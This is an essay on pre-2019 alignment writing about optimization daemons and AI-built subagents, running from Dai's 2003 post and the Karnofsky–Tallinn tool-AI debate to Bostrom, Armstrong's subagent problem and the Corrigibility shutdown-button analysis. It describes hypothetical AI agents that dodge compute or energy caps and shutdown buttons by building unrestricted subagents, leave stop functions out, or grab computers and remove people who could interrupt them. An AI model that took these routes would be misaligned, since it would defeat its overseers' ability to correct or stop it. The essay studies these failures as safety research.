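# Optimization daemons and unfriendly subagents: how MIRI and Arbital described them before 2019

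## What optimizers, agents and subagents are

An optimization daemon is an optimizer that arises inside a system as a by-product of heavy optimization, and its goal may differ from the goal of that optimization. A subagent is an agent that another agent builds, runs or recruits to carry out part of its plan. Before 2019, writers at and around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used both ideas to argue that a powerful AI system could contain or build a second optimizer with goals of its own. Researchers now mostly call daemons mesa-optimizers, a name that dates from 2019.

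MIRI is a nonprofit that does mathematical and computer-science research meant to reduce the risks of advanced AI. According to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, it began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, spent several years mainly explaining the problem to others, and in 2013 took its present name and turned to technical research. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog posts on reasoning, morality and AI, and MIRI says the community blog LessWrong grew out of them. Activity there had fallen to a fraction of its peak by 2015, according to the EA Forum, and the site didn't relaunch until late 2017.

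In between, much of the relevant writing went to Arbital, a website that Yudkowsky and the programmer Alexei Andreev began in 2015 and hoped to make a successor to Wikipedia. *Arbital postmortem* (Andreev, 2018) recounts that the site never found enough users, and the project ended in 2017. The LessWrong team later moved its pages to LessWrong. Their announcement, *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, credits Yudkowsky with about a quarter of a million words, mostly on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, also wrote there. Many of Arbital's pages therefore present Yudkowsky's own views, although they look like encyclopedia entries.

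### Measuring how hard a process optimizes

An optimizer is a system that searches among possibilities for ones that rank high by some criterion. Suppose a delivery firm has one van and must deliver parcels to ten addresses tomorrow. There are 3,628,800 possible schedules, each visiting the addresses in a different order, and the firm ranks a schedule higher the fewer total minutes late its parcels arrive. A program that searches for a high-ranking schedule is an optimizer.

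Optimization pressure is how strongly a process selects for outcomes that score well by some criterion. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, proposed a way to put a number on this, which he called optimization power. It takes a ranking of the outcomes and a way to count them. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the process reached, and divide by the number of all possible outcomes. That gives the chance that a blind draw would do equally well. Then take the reciprocal, and the logarithm to base 2:

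bits = log₂ (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

Hitting a target that a random try would hit about once in a million takes 20 bits of optimization, since 2 to the 20th power is 1,048,576. Each further bit halves the size of the target. Suppose the firm's program finds a schedule that only two others equal or beat. Then three of the 3,628,800 possible orders are at least that good, or one in 1,209,600, so the program has exerted about 20.2 bits. When the outcomes form a continuous range, the calculation uses a measure of volume instead of a count.

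The number depends heavily on what counts as a possible outcome. The best schedule for ten stops scores 21.8 bits if no other schedule ties with it, and the best for twenty stops scores about 61, even if the larger problem took no more ingenuity. A commenter on Yudkowsky's October 2008 follow-up post, *Measuring Optimization Power*, complained that the number seemed to depend mostly on the size of the problem. Yudkowsky granted that nobody can calculate it exactly outside small, formal domains, and offered it as an ideal for rougher measures to approximate.

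The other difficulty is that the measure ignores the time and memory a search uses. A program that checks all 3,628,800 schedules scores the same 21.8 bits as one that finds the best schedule after a few hundred steps. A commenter on *Optimization* objected that by this standard the best algorithm is usually an exhaustive search. Yudkowsky had already given a partial answer in the post, which was to divide the bits by the resources used, and he reserved the word "intelligence" for optimization that is efficient in this sense. In a later LessWrong discussion, *how to measure optimisation power*, a defender of the measure argued that it includes resource use implicitly, because a system that runs out of time or memory before it achieves anything scores zero. That argument works when there is a deadline, but it doesn't help the measure distinguish between two programs that both finish.

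Another commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* distinguished optimization power, which an observer can measure from the results, from effort, which depends on how the search works and is roughly the number of rounds times the work each round takes. People who talk about "applying optimization pressure" often mean effort. Power and effort tend to rise together, but a long search through poor candidates can take a lot of effort and yield few bits of optimization power.

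Yudkowsky's test for calling something an optimizer was whether thinking about its goals makes it easier to predict than thinking about its parts. Someone playing against Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would find it far easier to predict that it would win than to predict its moves. A coin that always lands heads fails the test, because "it always lands heads" already describes it completely, and saying that it wants heads adds nothing.

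He also treated a highly optimized outcome as strong evidence of an optimizer behind it. A commenter pointed out that this depends on how likely the outcome is with an optimizer compared with how likely it is without one. If any optimizer that might be present would exert at least 100 bits of optimization, an outcome worth only 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer, even though a blind draw would match it just once in 1,024 tries.

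Something can also be optimized without being an optimizer. Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla. Only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of its roughly 10²⁹ atoms would make a working car, and its designers found one, though better cars are possible. The car itself doesn't search for anything, and neither does a finished delivery schedule, however good it is. The arguments about daemons concern the less usual case in which a search produces something that itself searches.

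### Consequentialists and their goals

Some optimizers work by looking ahead. Arbital's page on consequentialist cognition describes a consequentialist as a system that can predict the outcomes of different actions, rank those outcomes, search for actions whose predicted outcomes rank high, and output those actions. This use of the word is unrelated to the ethical theory of the same name. A traveler who goes to the airport to be in Oxford tomorrow is being a consequentialist, and so is a chess program that searches many moves ahead, though only about chess. The page treats the ability to chain predictions across domains as important in human intelligence. For example, a winning chess move can lead to prize money, then to a rented car, and finally to milk from the supermarket.

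Other optimizers get similar results without forecasting. Natural selection produced spiders that spin webs, and the webs do, roughly speaking, exist to catch prey, but nothing in the process represents prey or the future. It keeps what worked before. A program that learns the video game Pong by repeating whatever moves won earlier points may be doing the same thing. Arbital calls this pseudoconsequentialism. It differs visibly from forecasting when conditions change, because such a process keeps producing what used to work until further selection changes it.

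In this literature, an agent is a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of a goal. The agents that matter most to the arguments are consequentialists. A consequentialist's goal is whatever its ranking of outcomes favors. Because the results of actions are usually uncertain, the agent also needs to weigh how much better one outcome is than another, which a utility function allows by assigning each outcome a number. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it expects this to help with something else. For an agent that runs the delivery firm's van, delivering parcels on time might be the final goal and having a full fuel tank an instrumental one.

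The philosopher Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue several of the same intermediate goals, called convergent instrumental goals, because these help with nearly any final goal. He discussed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking and technology, and acquiring resources. An agent that is shut down or given different goals stops working toward its original ones. Extra computing time would help the van agent whether it cared about punctuality or fuel.

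None of this requires a built-in urge. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* compares assuming such an urge to inferring that everyone on an airplane must enjoy buying plane tickets. The passengers bought tickets to get where they wanted to go.

Proponents limited the claim to most goals and most situations. A strategy also has to beat the alternatives, not just doing nothing. Paying $20,000 for a flight to San Francisco gets a traveler there, but so does paying $400. Bostrom added that acquiring more resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that has powerful rivals or no easy way to expand. But a modest goal does not by itself limit how many resources an agent can use. An agent that maximizes the probability of having made exactly 32 paperclips can always use more resources to count them again. The exception is a satisficer, which accepts any plan that passes a threshold.

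What counts as "most goals" is a matter of judgment. Arbital sketches a definition that considers all short programs that could serve as workable utility functions, and calls a strategy convergent if at least 90 percent of them seem to favor it. The page says that the threshold is arbitrary and the assessment intuitive. The intuition is strong for acquiring resources, but for a narrower strategy, such as building a particular kind of helper, one has to show that nothing else would do the job better.

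### Why skill is no guide to goals

According to the orthogonality thesis, capable agents that share many intermediate goals won't necessarily share final goals, or have good ones. As Bostrom states the thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, where intelligence means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends.

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* argues for this with a thought experiment in which aliens offer people a million dollars for every paperclip they make. People would have no special intellectual difficulty working out how to make a great many paperclips. Since they could do that reasoning for pay, a machine could do the same reasoning with paperclips as its final goal. The weak form of the thesis is that such an agent exists somewhere among all possible designs. The strong form adds that the agent need not be twisted or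 inefficient in any way, and could be at least as good at making paperclips as an equally intelligent agent that did it for the money.

The main philosophical objection to the thesis comes from the view that anyone who truly understands what is right must feel moved to do it. On that view, a brilliant paperclip maker has failed to understand something. Bostrom replied that this may be so, and that the machine may even fall short of full rationality, but that it could still be excellent at prediction and planning, the abilities that determine how much it can do. This answers the objection, but the thesis remains a claim about what is possible. Bostrom noted that the thesis does not make it easy to give a machine a goal of one's choosing. It also does not settle which goals a particular method of building machines will tend to produce.

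The thesis matters here because it rules out inferring a planner's goals from its competence. Suppose the delivery firm discovers that its software contains a very good planner nobody knew about. The firm can't tell from the quality of the plans what the planner is planning for. It needs other evidence, above all about how the planner got there.

### How a second optimizer can appear

A search can produce an optimizer that nobody wrote or asked for. Suppose the firm now wants a program that turns any day's orders into a schedule, rather than a single schedule for tomorrow. It sets up an automatic search that generates candidate programs, runs each on last year's orders, keeps those with the fewest late minutes, varies them and repeats. Many candidates will be rules of thumb, such as "nearest address first". But one effective way to do well on every sort of day is to work out what would follow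 from different schedules and choose accordingly, so a long enough search might find a program that does this. That program would be a consequentialist. Arbital's *Optimization daemons* calls an optimizer that arises in this way a "daemon".

The planner's goal need not be punctuality. If the days with little idling last year were also the days with few late parcels, a planner that minimizes the time the van stands still would score about as well as one that minimizes lateness. The search compares only scores, so it could select either one. But if a customer is home only after three o'clock, the planner that minimizes idling would send the van at noon, when nobody is there, because waiting would count as idling.

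This could not have happened in the original set-up, because the candidates were lists of ten addresses, and a list cannot plan, however strong the optimization pressure. Arbital therefore raises the worry about searches over a sufficiently general range of candidates, where "do consequentialist reasoning" is part of some of the best answers. Its precedent is natural selection, which does not plan but produced humans, who do. The page presents this as a concern and does not claim to have shown that it will happen in machines.

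A second optimizer can also arise because an agent builds it. Suppose the scheduling job goes to a consequentialist agent that can write and run software. It predicts that traffic will ruin any fixed schedule by noon, and that a separate program that watches the roads and reroutes the van would prevent many late minutes. So it writes and runs that program. The new program is a subagent, built because the agent foresaw that it would be useful. Arbital lists building subagents with identical goals among the behaviors to expect by default from an AI that is capable enough and understands its situation.

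The builder, unlike the search, has a reason to get its helper's goal right, since a helper that minimized idling would make the parcels late. But it may have no reason to copy a restriction that its programmers placed on it. Arbital gives the example of an AI whose goals include having an off-switch, but which may still build subagents without one. If the firm's dispatcher can stop the scheduling agent by pressing a button, the agent's goal of keeping late minutes low doesn't require the same button to stop the program rerouting the van.

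The two routes can also combine. An agent that wants a helper but doesn't know how to write one may search through candidate programs and keep the one that scores best. The agent intended to create a helper, but neither it nor its programmers chose the helper's goal.

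## Early forms of the worry, 2003 to 2014

Parts of the argument about daemons predate the term. One early version compared AI systems to human brains, which natural selection shaped but which no longer do what selection favored. Other versions came from a dispute about whether an AI that only gives advice would be safe.

### Humans and their genes

On 31 December 2003 Wei Dai sent a short post titled "'friendly' humans?" to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI that predated LessWrong. Yudkowsky had coined the term "Friendly AI" two years earlier for an AI whose goals fit with what humans want. Dai asked why humans are not friendly to their genes in this sense. Brains evolved because they helped genes spread, yet whole societies were having too few children to replace themselves, even though they were richer than any before them.

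Dai's explanation relied on memes, ideas that can spread from person to person whether or not they benefit their carriers. In his account, people had once kept reproducing because of built-in desires and beliefs they learned as children, above all belief in a God who wants humans to be fertile. Birth control then let people satisfy the desires without having children, and the printing press and later inventions spread rival ideas faster than genes or protective beliefs could adapt. Dai expected a superintelligence to get around its built-in desires and constraints just as easily. It might also find its programmers' reasons for being good to humans as silly as he found the command to fill the earth.

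The point about birth control is close to the later idea. Sexual desire led to children only as long as sex did, and birth control lets people have sex without having children. The scheduling planner that minimized idling had the same weakness, since it did well only while idle days were also late days.

The point about memes is different because it concerns a mind whose goals change after it has formed. It is closer to what Yudkowsky called a "philosophical crisis" in 2001, in which an AI discovers a fact, such as a deliberate lie by its programmers, that destroys its trust in them. Dai thinks this discussion probably influenced his post.

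Dai's remedies deal only with memes. He suggested building just one superintelligence, since it, unlike a person, might not need memes. If there were several, their makers could try to stop them from communicating, especially about philosophy. If a single system consisted of several internal agents, its makers could give those agents communication channels unsuited to passing on memes. These measures would not stop a solitary superintelligence from discovering its own equivalent of birth control. Dai later republished the post as *My 2003 Post on the Evolutionary Argument for AI Misalignment* and wrote that it had aged well apart from its last paragraph, which contains the remedies.

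One reader of the republished post doubted that memes had much to do with falling birth rates. Experiments by the researcher John Calhoun had suggested that crowded rodents also breed less, and corrupted philosophy can't be the cause in rodents. Another reader answered that hunter-gatherers, whose whole families shared one room, lived closer together than most people in Tokyo do now. The dispute matters little for the lesson about AI, because even if crowding is the cause, brains that evolved under one set of conditions still stopped serving reproduction under another.

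In Dai's post, programmers set out to build a superintelligence, and their problem is keeping it loyal. The post does not include an optimizer that nobody intended to build, a possibility for which Arbital later cited natural selection as a precedent.

Dai says the post went mostly unnoticed, and that he had largely forgotten it until he saw it cited under mesa-optimization on LessWrong's wiki. He believes MIRI probably reinvented the idea around 2016. He remembers going to a MIRI workshop on decision theory and hearing people distinguish outer alignment, which is about giving a system the right criterion, from inner alignment, which is about whether the resulting system pursues it. The distinction seemed new to him. We can't date the idea precisely from one person's memory of a workshop, but his account suggests that MIRI did not get it from his post.

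### A planner that only reports

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, did not recommend donating to MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. One of his objections was that the institute neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

Karnofsky's model of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one for the user to follow, adjust or ignore. He said that a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximize some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool shows it to the user, along with its likely effects and some alternatives. He argued that the tool has no instruction to maximize anything, so it makes no sense to say that it wants something,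 and there is no reason to expect it to deceive anyone. He contrasted this with an AI that has goals but whose makers confine it to answering questions.

Karnofsky had sketched the program a year earlier, in an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). In that version, the program first turns the user's request into a utility function. Then, for every possible action, it predicts the outcome, scores that outcome with the utility function, and keeps the action if its score beats the best so far. At the end, it reports the best action and its predicted consequences.

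Karnofsky thought only the prediction function had to exceed what existing people and computers could do. He expected it to come from working out how humans make predictions and running the same method on better hardware. He asked Tallinn which part of the program worried him, and Tallinn named the prediction function.

Tallinn had several worries about such a system. He pointed out that a trivial "master" program could repeatedly ask the tool for the best action and carry it out, which would make the combination an agent. Karnofsky agreed that this would probably work, but the danger there comes from what someone attaches to the tool. Tallinn also worried that the calculation itself could do harm, for example if the system turned the whole planet into computing hardware to work out or check an answer.

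He came closest to the later idea when he observed that nearly every AI system contains sub-functions explicitly designed to maximize something. He concluded that a safe optimizer would have to be a satisficer in each of its parts as well as overall. But the sub-functions he had in mind were apparently ordinary components, and he did not suggest that a new one might appear by itself. Karnofsky replied that the argument had never made sense to him except for programs that rewrite their own code or collect their own data.

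Yudkowsky had replied to the 2012 post by September of that year, objecting to the step in the loop that goes through every possible action. A computer that checks a billion delivery schedules a second would take about four milliseconds to check every possible order of ten stops, but about 77 years for twenty stops. A system that plans in the real world has far more options, so it must choose which ones to examine.

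He pointed out that Google Maps doesn't check every route either. To design something like it, he would start with A*, a standard method that first extends the partial routes with the lowest sum of distance covered and estimated distance left. If that took too long, he would try weighted A*, which gives the estimate more weight. Weighted A* is faster, and its route is at most a known multiple of the shortest route's length. But which route it returns depends on the details of the algorithm, even if the program calculates the exact length of every route it examines. For open-ended problems, the answer would depend both on what the utility function favors and on which ideas the search generates easily.

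Yudkowsky used Rubik's Cube to show how much a strong planner might have to do. Counting the moves in a proposed solution is trivial, but there is no perfect measure of how far one position is from another, so a search can't simply reduce the distance with each move. By his account, it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. People can't find such solutions in their heads, so they studied the structure of the puzzle and wrote a program that searches better than human brains do. Yudkowsky argued that to beat humanity's best result, a planner must therefore be able to do original computer science research and write its own code.

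A later reader called this claim the crux but wondered whether it was true. Humans might have one general learning algorithm that they use to pick up more specialized methods, and a copy of it would be enough. Part of Karnofsky's picture would then hold, but the planner would still use search methods that its programmers did not write, whether it stored them as code or as learned habits.

Yudkowsky's account is a step toward an internal optimizer because its strong planner writes and runs further programs, some of which also search, whereas Karnofsky's sketch has a single search with visible steps. One commenter came closer to the later worry and suggested that a system that writes new programs for internal experiments would be both more effective and riskier than a chess program with one fixed method.

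But nobody in the exchange said that such a program might have a different goal. A search that returns a route 5 percent longer than the best one is imperfect, but it doesn't necessarily have a different goal. A planner that writes a program to solve Rubik's Cube is also more like an agent building a subagent than a search producing a daemon by accident, because the planner has every reason to give the program the right goal.

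Much of Yudkowsky's reply was about a different danger, a badly chosen criterion. In an example he borrowed from a commenter, someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The planner predicts that the patient will commit suicide if told that death is imminent and unavoidable, so it reports that. This gets rid of the disease at no cost. The failure involves only one optimizer, which does exactly what its criterion rewards.

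The two men also disagreed about how well people could see inside a tool. Karnofsky thought ordinary software already solves this problem, since Google Maps doesn't reason as he does but gives him results he can understand. Yudkowsky mentioned the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought its predictions would be much harder to explain. Karnofsky guessed that its developers had good ways of explaining them. Neither man settled the question, which matters for internal optimizers because a user who sees only the winning action and its predicted effects can't tell what sort of process found it.

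### A search that manages itself

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, looked more closely at what might happen during the search. He granted that ordinary software poses no comparable danger, but thought it infeasible to write a special program for every job a general intelligence could do. As AI improved, programmers could leave more of the thinking to it. In the extreme case, they would give it a formal test of success and let it search for something that passes. He saw "(at least) two places where trouble could then arise".

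One danger Bostrom described was that the AI's solution could be "not just unexpected but radically unintended". Confining the AI to giving advice would not remove this risk, because a user might follow the advice. In one of his examples from circuit design, an evolutionary algorithm had to produce an oscillator without a capacitor, a component that seemed indispensable. The researchers at first concluded that the resulting circuit should not work. It turned out to be using the tracks on its circuit board as an aerial to pick up and amplify signals from nearby computers. Bostrom also described flour beetles that scientists bred for small populations. The beetles had fewer young and developed more slowly, as one might hope, but they also became more cannibalistic.

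These cases show that a search can satisfy its criterion in ways nobody expected, but none of them shows a search producing another search. The makeshift radio receiver, like the Toyota Corolla, is a product of optimization that does not itself optimize anything.

The other source of trouble was the software's own operation. Bostrom wrote that if a sophisticated search could manage itself intelligently, the machine "may begin to seem less like a mere tool and more like an agent". It might plan which areas to explore first, which methods to use, what data to gather and how to divide its computing time. While looking for a plan likely to find a solution within the time allowed, it might come across one that begins with acquiring more computers and eliminating anyone who could interrupt it. In a table comparing types of AI, he wrote that "secondary, internal search and planning processes" might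 find dangerous ways of carrying out the main search.

Karnofsky's distinction leaves out how the tool does its own calculation. The tool does not carry out the plan it recommends to the user, but it has to carry out the calculation that produces the plan. If it also plans how to do that calculation, it acts on that second plan without asking anyone. A scheduling tool that does not control the van could still take over other computers to finish the schedule by morning.

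The internal planner in Bostrom's account seeks more computers to help it pass the test that the user set, not to serve a different goal, as a daemon might. This is a case of convergent instrumental goals.

Bostrom did not think the search methods of 2014 were dangerous. He thought a program would probably need a picture of the world about as rich as an ordinary adult's to come up with a workable plan for taking over the world. Faster computers alone would not be enough, because the number of possible plans grows too quickly for brute force.

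His premise that a strong search will manage its own computation has some independent support. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gathered examples of neural networks that do better when they can choose which parts of an input to concentrate on, how long to compute, or which data to learn from. Choosing where to look in an image is far from planning to acquire computers, however. Branwen had considered the danger of planners inside a tool mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, a language model that learned by predicting text, could imitate agents. This imitation is evidence that a predictor can behave like an agent, but it doesn't show that an agent was managing GPT-3's own computation.

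A reader of Bostrom's chapter objected that some searches are too transparent to generate agents internally. Anyone can pause a general-purpose constraint solver, a program that looks for values meeting a list of conditions, and see exactly what it will do next, even if its final answer is hard to predict. The reader thought that only opaque searches, such as those that use neural networks, could generate agents. This objection limits Bostrom's argument but does not refute it. He was discussing searches powerful and general enough to amount to general intelligence, and nobody has shown that such a search could be that transparent.

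Bostrom suggested that it may be better to build an agent on purpose than to let one emerge by accident. If its designers kept its values separate from its beliefs, they would know where to look for the goals that guide its choices. This works only if the system has no goals elsewhere. An agent built on purpose also needs to search for plans, and its search could develop the same internal processes as a tool's.

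In 2014 there was still no explanation of why an internal planner would work toward a different goal. Dai had described a mind that abandons what shaped it, but he meant one that programmers build deliberately. Bostrom's planner arises unintentionally but still serves the original criterion. In these texts, neither they nor Yudkowsky had pointed out that a search that compares only scores can keep a planner with the wrong goal, or asked what such a planner would do if it understood that the search was testing it.

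## Subagents an AI builds on purpose, 2015 to 2017

Bostrom's search produced a planner that nobody had asked for. An agent that deliberately builds a helper poses a different problem, which arises even if the helper has exactly the goal its builder intended. Suppose the delivery firm limits its scheduling agent to one hour of computing time a day. The agent can use ten minutes of that hour to write a second program with the same goal and start it on rented machines. The second program can then schedule the van with no limit on its computing time, while the agent stays within its own limit.

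This works because the limit covers only what the agent itself does. The second program's computing time doesn't count against the limit, but any late minutes it prevents still count toward the goal, which depends on how the day turns out.

### Armstrong's cases

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, collected several such cases in a short 2015 post, *The subagent problem is really hard*. An AI that must achieve something within a fixed number of computer cycles can build a subagent with the same goal but no limit, as long as it finishes building the subagent within its own limit. A cap on energy fails the same way. An oracle, an AI that may only answer questions, can stay in its box as instructed while planning to create a copy of itself outside. A satisficer, which only has to reach a threshold score, can do so by creating a maximizer, which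 always seeks the highest score.

Armstrong's main concern was the off switch. Installing one is trivial, and he thought it possible to give an AI a motive to let people use it. But, as in Arbital's off-switch example, the AI's subagents might not share that motive, and turning off the original AI achieves little once they have taken over the task.

He concluded that, whatever an AI's motivation, creating subagents that share it is almost always a good idea. This amounts to calling subagent creation a convergent instrumental goal, with the usual qualification that building a helper takes effort, may go wrong, and has to beat the alternatives. A helper becomes more valuable as the limits on the AI get tighter. A second scheduler adds little for an agent with unlimited computing time, but it may be the only way for an agent with one hour a day to do the job well.

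### Why a ban needs a definition

Programmers who wanted to forbid subagents would first have to define them, which Armstrong thought almost impossible. He asked whether the term covers a corporation, an employee, or a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally communicate. Another of his examples was a pile of rocks with water running through it, which could be conceptual art or a slow computer.

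The best definition of a subagent Armstrong had found was a reactive intelligence that can plan. A meteor heading for Earth would normally have a large effect on the future, but a planner with a stake in that future would divert it. One could therefore look for subagents by checking whether something cancels out large natural events. He saw that an AI would respond to this definition by building subagents that don't react in the way it specifies. Strange cases could even reverse the result, such as an alien agent on an asteroid that will reshape the solar system only if it detects no subagent on Earth.

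In January 2016 Armstrong tried instead to measure how much information a possible subagent processes. In his example, an AI is trying to get a paperclip that lies behind one of a hundred doors, and opening any door seals the rest. The AI is about to go to sleep, but it can program a simple robot to act for it, and a few seconds later an announcement will reveal the right door. A robot that picks a door at random succeeds 1 percent of the time, while one that uses the announcement always succeeds. The difference in success rates shows how much information the robot processes itself. Armstrong still expected the approach to fail without another idea.

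*Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong, makes a broader objection to bans. It considers penalizing an agent for deceiving its programmers, blocking its shutdown button or constructing agents without such buttons. It argues that a penalty for deception merely gives the agent a reason to search for exotic methods of deception that the definition misses. Even if the search fails, the programmers have built a machine that looks for ways around them. The paper compares this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to fight the heating coil. Its goal is an agent that never has an incentive to deceive.

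### The shutdown button in *Corrigibility*

An AI is corrigible, in the paper's sense, if it cooperates with what its makers regard as a correction. A corrigible AI creates new agents only if they are corrigible too. Soares and colleagues studied a simple version of the problem by modeling an agent with a shutdown button. The agent takes one action, which may include building something, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and then takes a final action.

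They listed five requirements for its utility function:

1. It makes the agent shut down when someone presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It gives the agent no incentive to cause the press.
4. It makes the agent build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it leaves the agent pursuing its ordinary goal.

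Let U_N be the utility function for the ordinary goal and U_S one that rewards shutting down. If the agent simply switches from U_N to U_S when someone presses the button, it has a stake in whether that happens. When shutdown pays too little, the agent has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. When it pays too much, the agent might do harm on purpose so that they press it. A variation on a technique of Armstrong's, called utility indifference, removes this stake by adding a correction f to U_S. The correction depends on the agent's first action, a:

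f(a) = E[U_N | button not pressed, a] − E[U_S | button pressed, a]

Here E is the expected value. With the correction, the agent expects the same total in both cases, namely what U_N would give it if nobody pressed the button.

The correction also removes any reason to build helpers that obey the button. For example, if the scheduling agent could save a little time by writing its rerouting program without a stop function, it would have no reason to include one.

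| | With a stop function | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Expected U_N if nobody presses the button | 100 | 101 |
| Expected U_S if somebody presses it | 10 | −1,000 |
| Correction f | 90 | 1,101 |
| Total if somebody presses it | 100 | 101 |

The program without a stop function scores terribly on U_S, but the correction compensates the agent for the whole loss. So the agent expects 101 instead of 100 whether or not anybody presses the button, and it leaves out the stop function. Soares and colleagues proved that this holds no matter how small the gain in U_N or how large the loss in U_S. Their own example was an agent that is about to start a construction project and will write the control software for the heavy machinery. It would not accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery halt when someone presses the button.

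They traced the failure to a conflict between the fourth and fifth requirements. A pure U_N maximizer would put no resources into stop functions, so an agent that behaves exactly like one until someone presses the button can't put any into them either. They also couldn't tell the agent to pass on its shutdown behavior "at all costs", because it might then use up valuable resources checking and rechecking that it could shut down. The right amount of resources lies somewhere in between, and they did not know how to set it. Armstrong's own version of utility indifference avoids this failure, but an agent that uses it acts as if it had false beliefs and takes bad gambles.

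It was also unclear what shutdown should mean for an agent that was operating machines. Stopping the machines at once might endanger people nearby, but dismantling a half-finished building first would keep parts of the agent running for hours or days.

The theorem covers one way of combining two utility functions, although Soares and colleagues suspected that no simple combination would meet all five requirements. The theorem also shows only that the agent won't give anything up to include a stop function. If the agent could include one without giving anything up, it would have no reason to leave it out.

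### Satisficers that build maximizers

A satisficer might seem safer, because it doesn't need the last bit of performance gained by leaving out a stop function. Yudkowsky took up this idea on his Arbital page *Mild optimization*. He wanted an AI that paints one car pink when asked and then stops, without putting enormous effort into making sure the car is pink.

A modest goal does not guarantee this. An agent meant to make 32 paperclips can keep recounting them, and an AI whose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise could likewise always use more resources to raise its chance of success. Yudkowsky's improved version accepts any policy with an expected utility of at least 0.95. The AI can then stop early but doesn't have to, because a plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success also passes.

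Suppose a satisficer accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.9. Doing the job itself scores 0.95, and building a maximizer to do it scores 0.99. Both plans pass, and nothing in the satisficer's rule favors the first.

Yudkowsky called satisficing reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. It is consistent because a satisficer can approve of its own way of choosing and is content to build another satisficer. Stability would also require the satisficer to reject other ways of choosing, but it may be just as content to build a maximizer or become one.

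The rule doesn't favor the maximizer either. If the satisficer takes the first acceptable plan it finds and considers doing the job itself first, it will never build one. The rule therefore allows the satisficer to build a maximizer, but how likely it is to do so depends on how it searches. Armstrong's 2011 LessWrong post is titled *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, which is a stronger claim than this example supports. Still, an agent that makes thousands of such choices has many chances to build a maximizer, and one may be enough. A stricter threshold can make matters worse, since at 0.97 building the maximizer would be the only acceptable plan of the two.

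The extra optimization can come from something less than a complete agent. Yudkowsky pointed out that at many steps in a calculation, picking the highest-ranking option is as easy as picking a random good one. In 2011 Tallinn proposed that a safe optimizer would have to be a satisficer in each of its parts, but this would solve the problem only if the parts stayed the same. Yudkowsky made a similar exception for an AI that uses fixed, known satisficing algorithms at every step and never sets up anything more complicated than a pocket calculator. Those conditions would rule out the scheduling agent's rerouting program.

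Yudkowsky saw more promise in the quantilizer, a design by the MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor, though he did not think it was quite what people want. Roughly, a quantilizer compares outcomes with what would happen if it did nothing, and aims for a random outcome from, say, the best 1 percent. It never narrows the possibilities further than that, so it does not treat a plan to build a more powerful optimizer as being just as acceptable as any other good plan. It may fall short when a good long-term result would be very unlikely without intervention.

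He also wanted an AI to count the effort of whatever it creates as part of its own. A clever enough person might build an AI because that is easier than doing the work, and an AI could do the same. He argued that building a second AI that optimizes hard should not count as mild optimization, however little effort it takes the first, and that any daemons the first AI deliberately creates should count toward its effort too. To count all this, the AI would need a measure of optimization power that works in the real world, and Yudkowsky's measure in bits does not.

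### Limits that would cover the helpers

Armstrong could not define subagents, so he looked at ways to limit what they achieve. Methods for reducing an AI's total impact would let it have subagents but keep it from influencing the world much, directly or through them. If the measure of impact has a hole, though, the AI may be able to exploit it, and there may still be subagents around. Yudkowsky noted that an AI built to minimize its impact will push the measure as close to zero as it can, which tends to break a measure with even a subtle flaw. He hoped mild optimization would reduce that pressure, but this requires the mildness to be stable.

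Armstrong thought the most promising version was an AI that makes sure nobody can later detect that it existed. It would have to erase its traces, presumably including its subagents. But useful work is also a trace, so the programmers would have to make an exception for the work they want and define that exception precisely enough to exclude every subagent.

A narrower rule would limit only the influence that remains after shutdown, so the AI would break it if anything carried on its work afterward. Armstrong found a way around this as well. The AI could build powerful subagents that carefully reverse their influence if someone destroys the original. It would then satisfy the rule, which would not limit what the subagents did before the shutdown.

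The remaining remedy is to make subagents inherit the restrictions of the agent that builds them. Armstrong pointed out that a corrigible agent doesn't currently want to build subagents that will obey the preferences it may have after a later correction. He had also worked on a kind of agent he called "pre-corriged", which would at least want to keep control of its subagents. If the subagents stayed aligned with the original agent, commanding it to die could make them all die too, but he knew of no well-defined goal of dying to give them.

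In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), Koen Holtman found that several of his agent designs avoid building some types of unstoppable subagent but not others. In his example, a subagent runs a new assembly line that makes only petrol engines, not whole cars, and none of the designs had any incentive to give it a stop function. Holtman expected that in most situations an agent would still want some control over its helpers, because being able to stop and redirect them helps it achieve its goal. He also suggested making components with built-in stop functions the cheapest on the market. That would work for the agent in *Corrigibility*, which leaves stop functions out only when they cost something. The incentive to keep control is less reassuring, because people may not be able to stop a helper that its builder can stop. If the firm shuts down the scheduling agent first, it may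 lose its only means of stopping the rerouting program.

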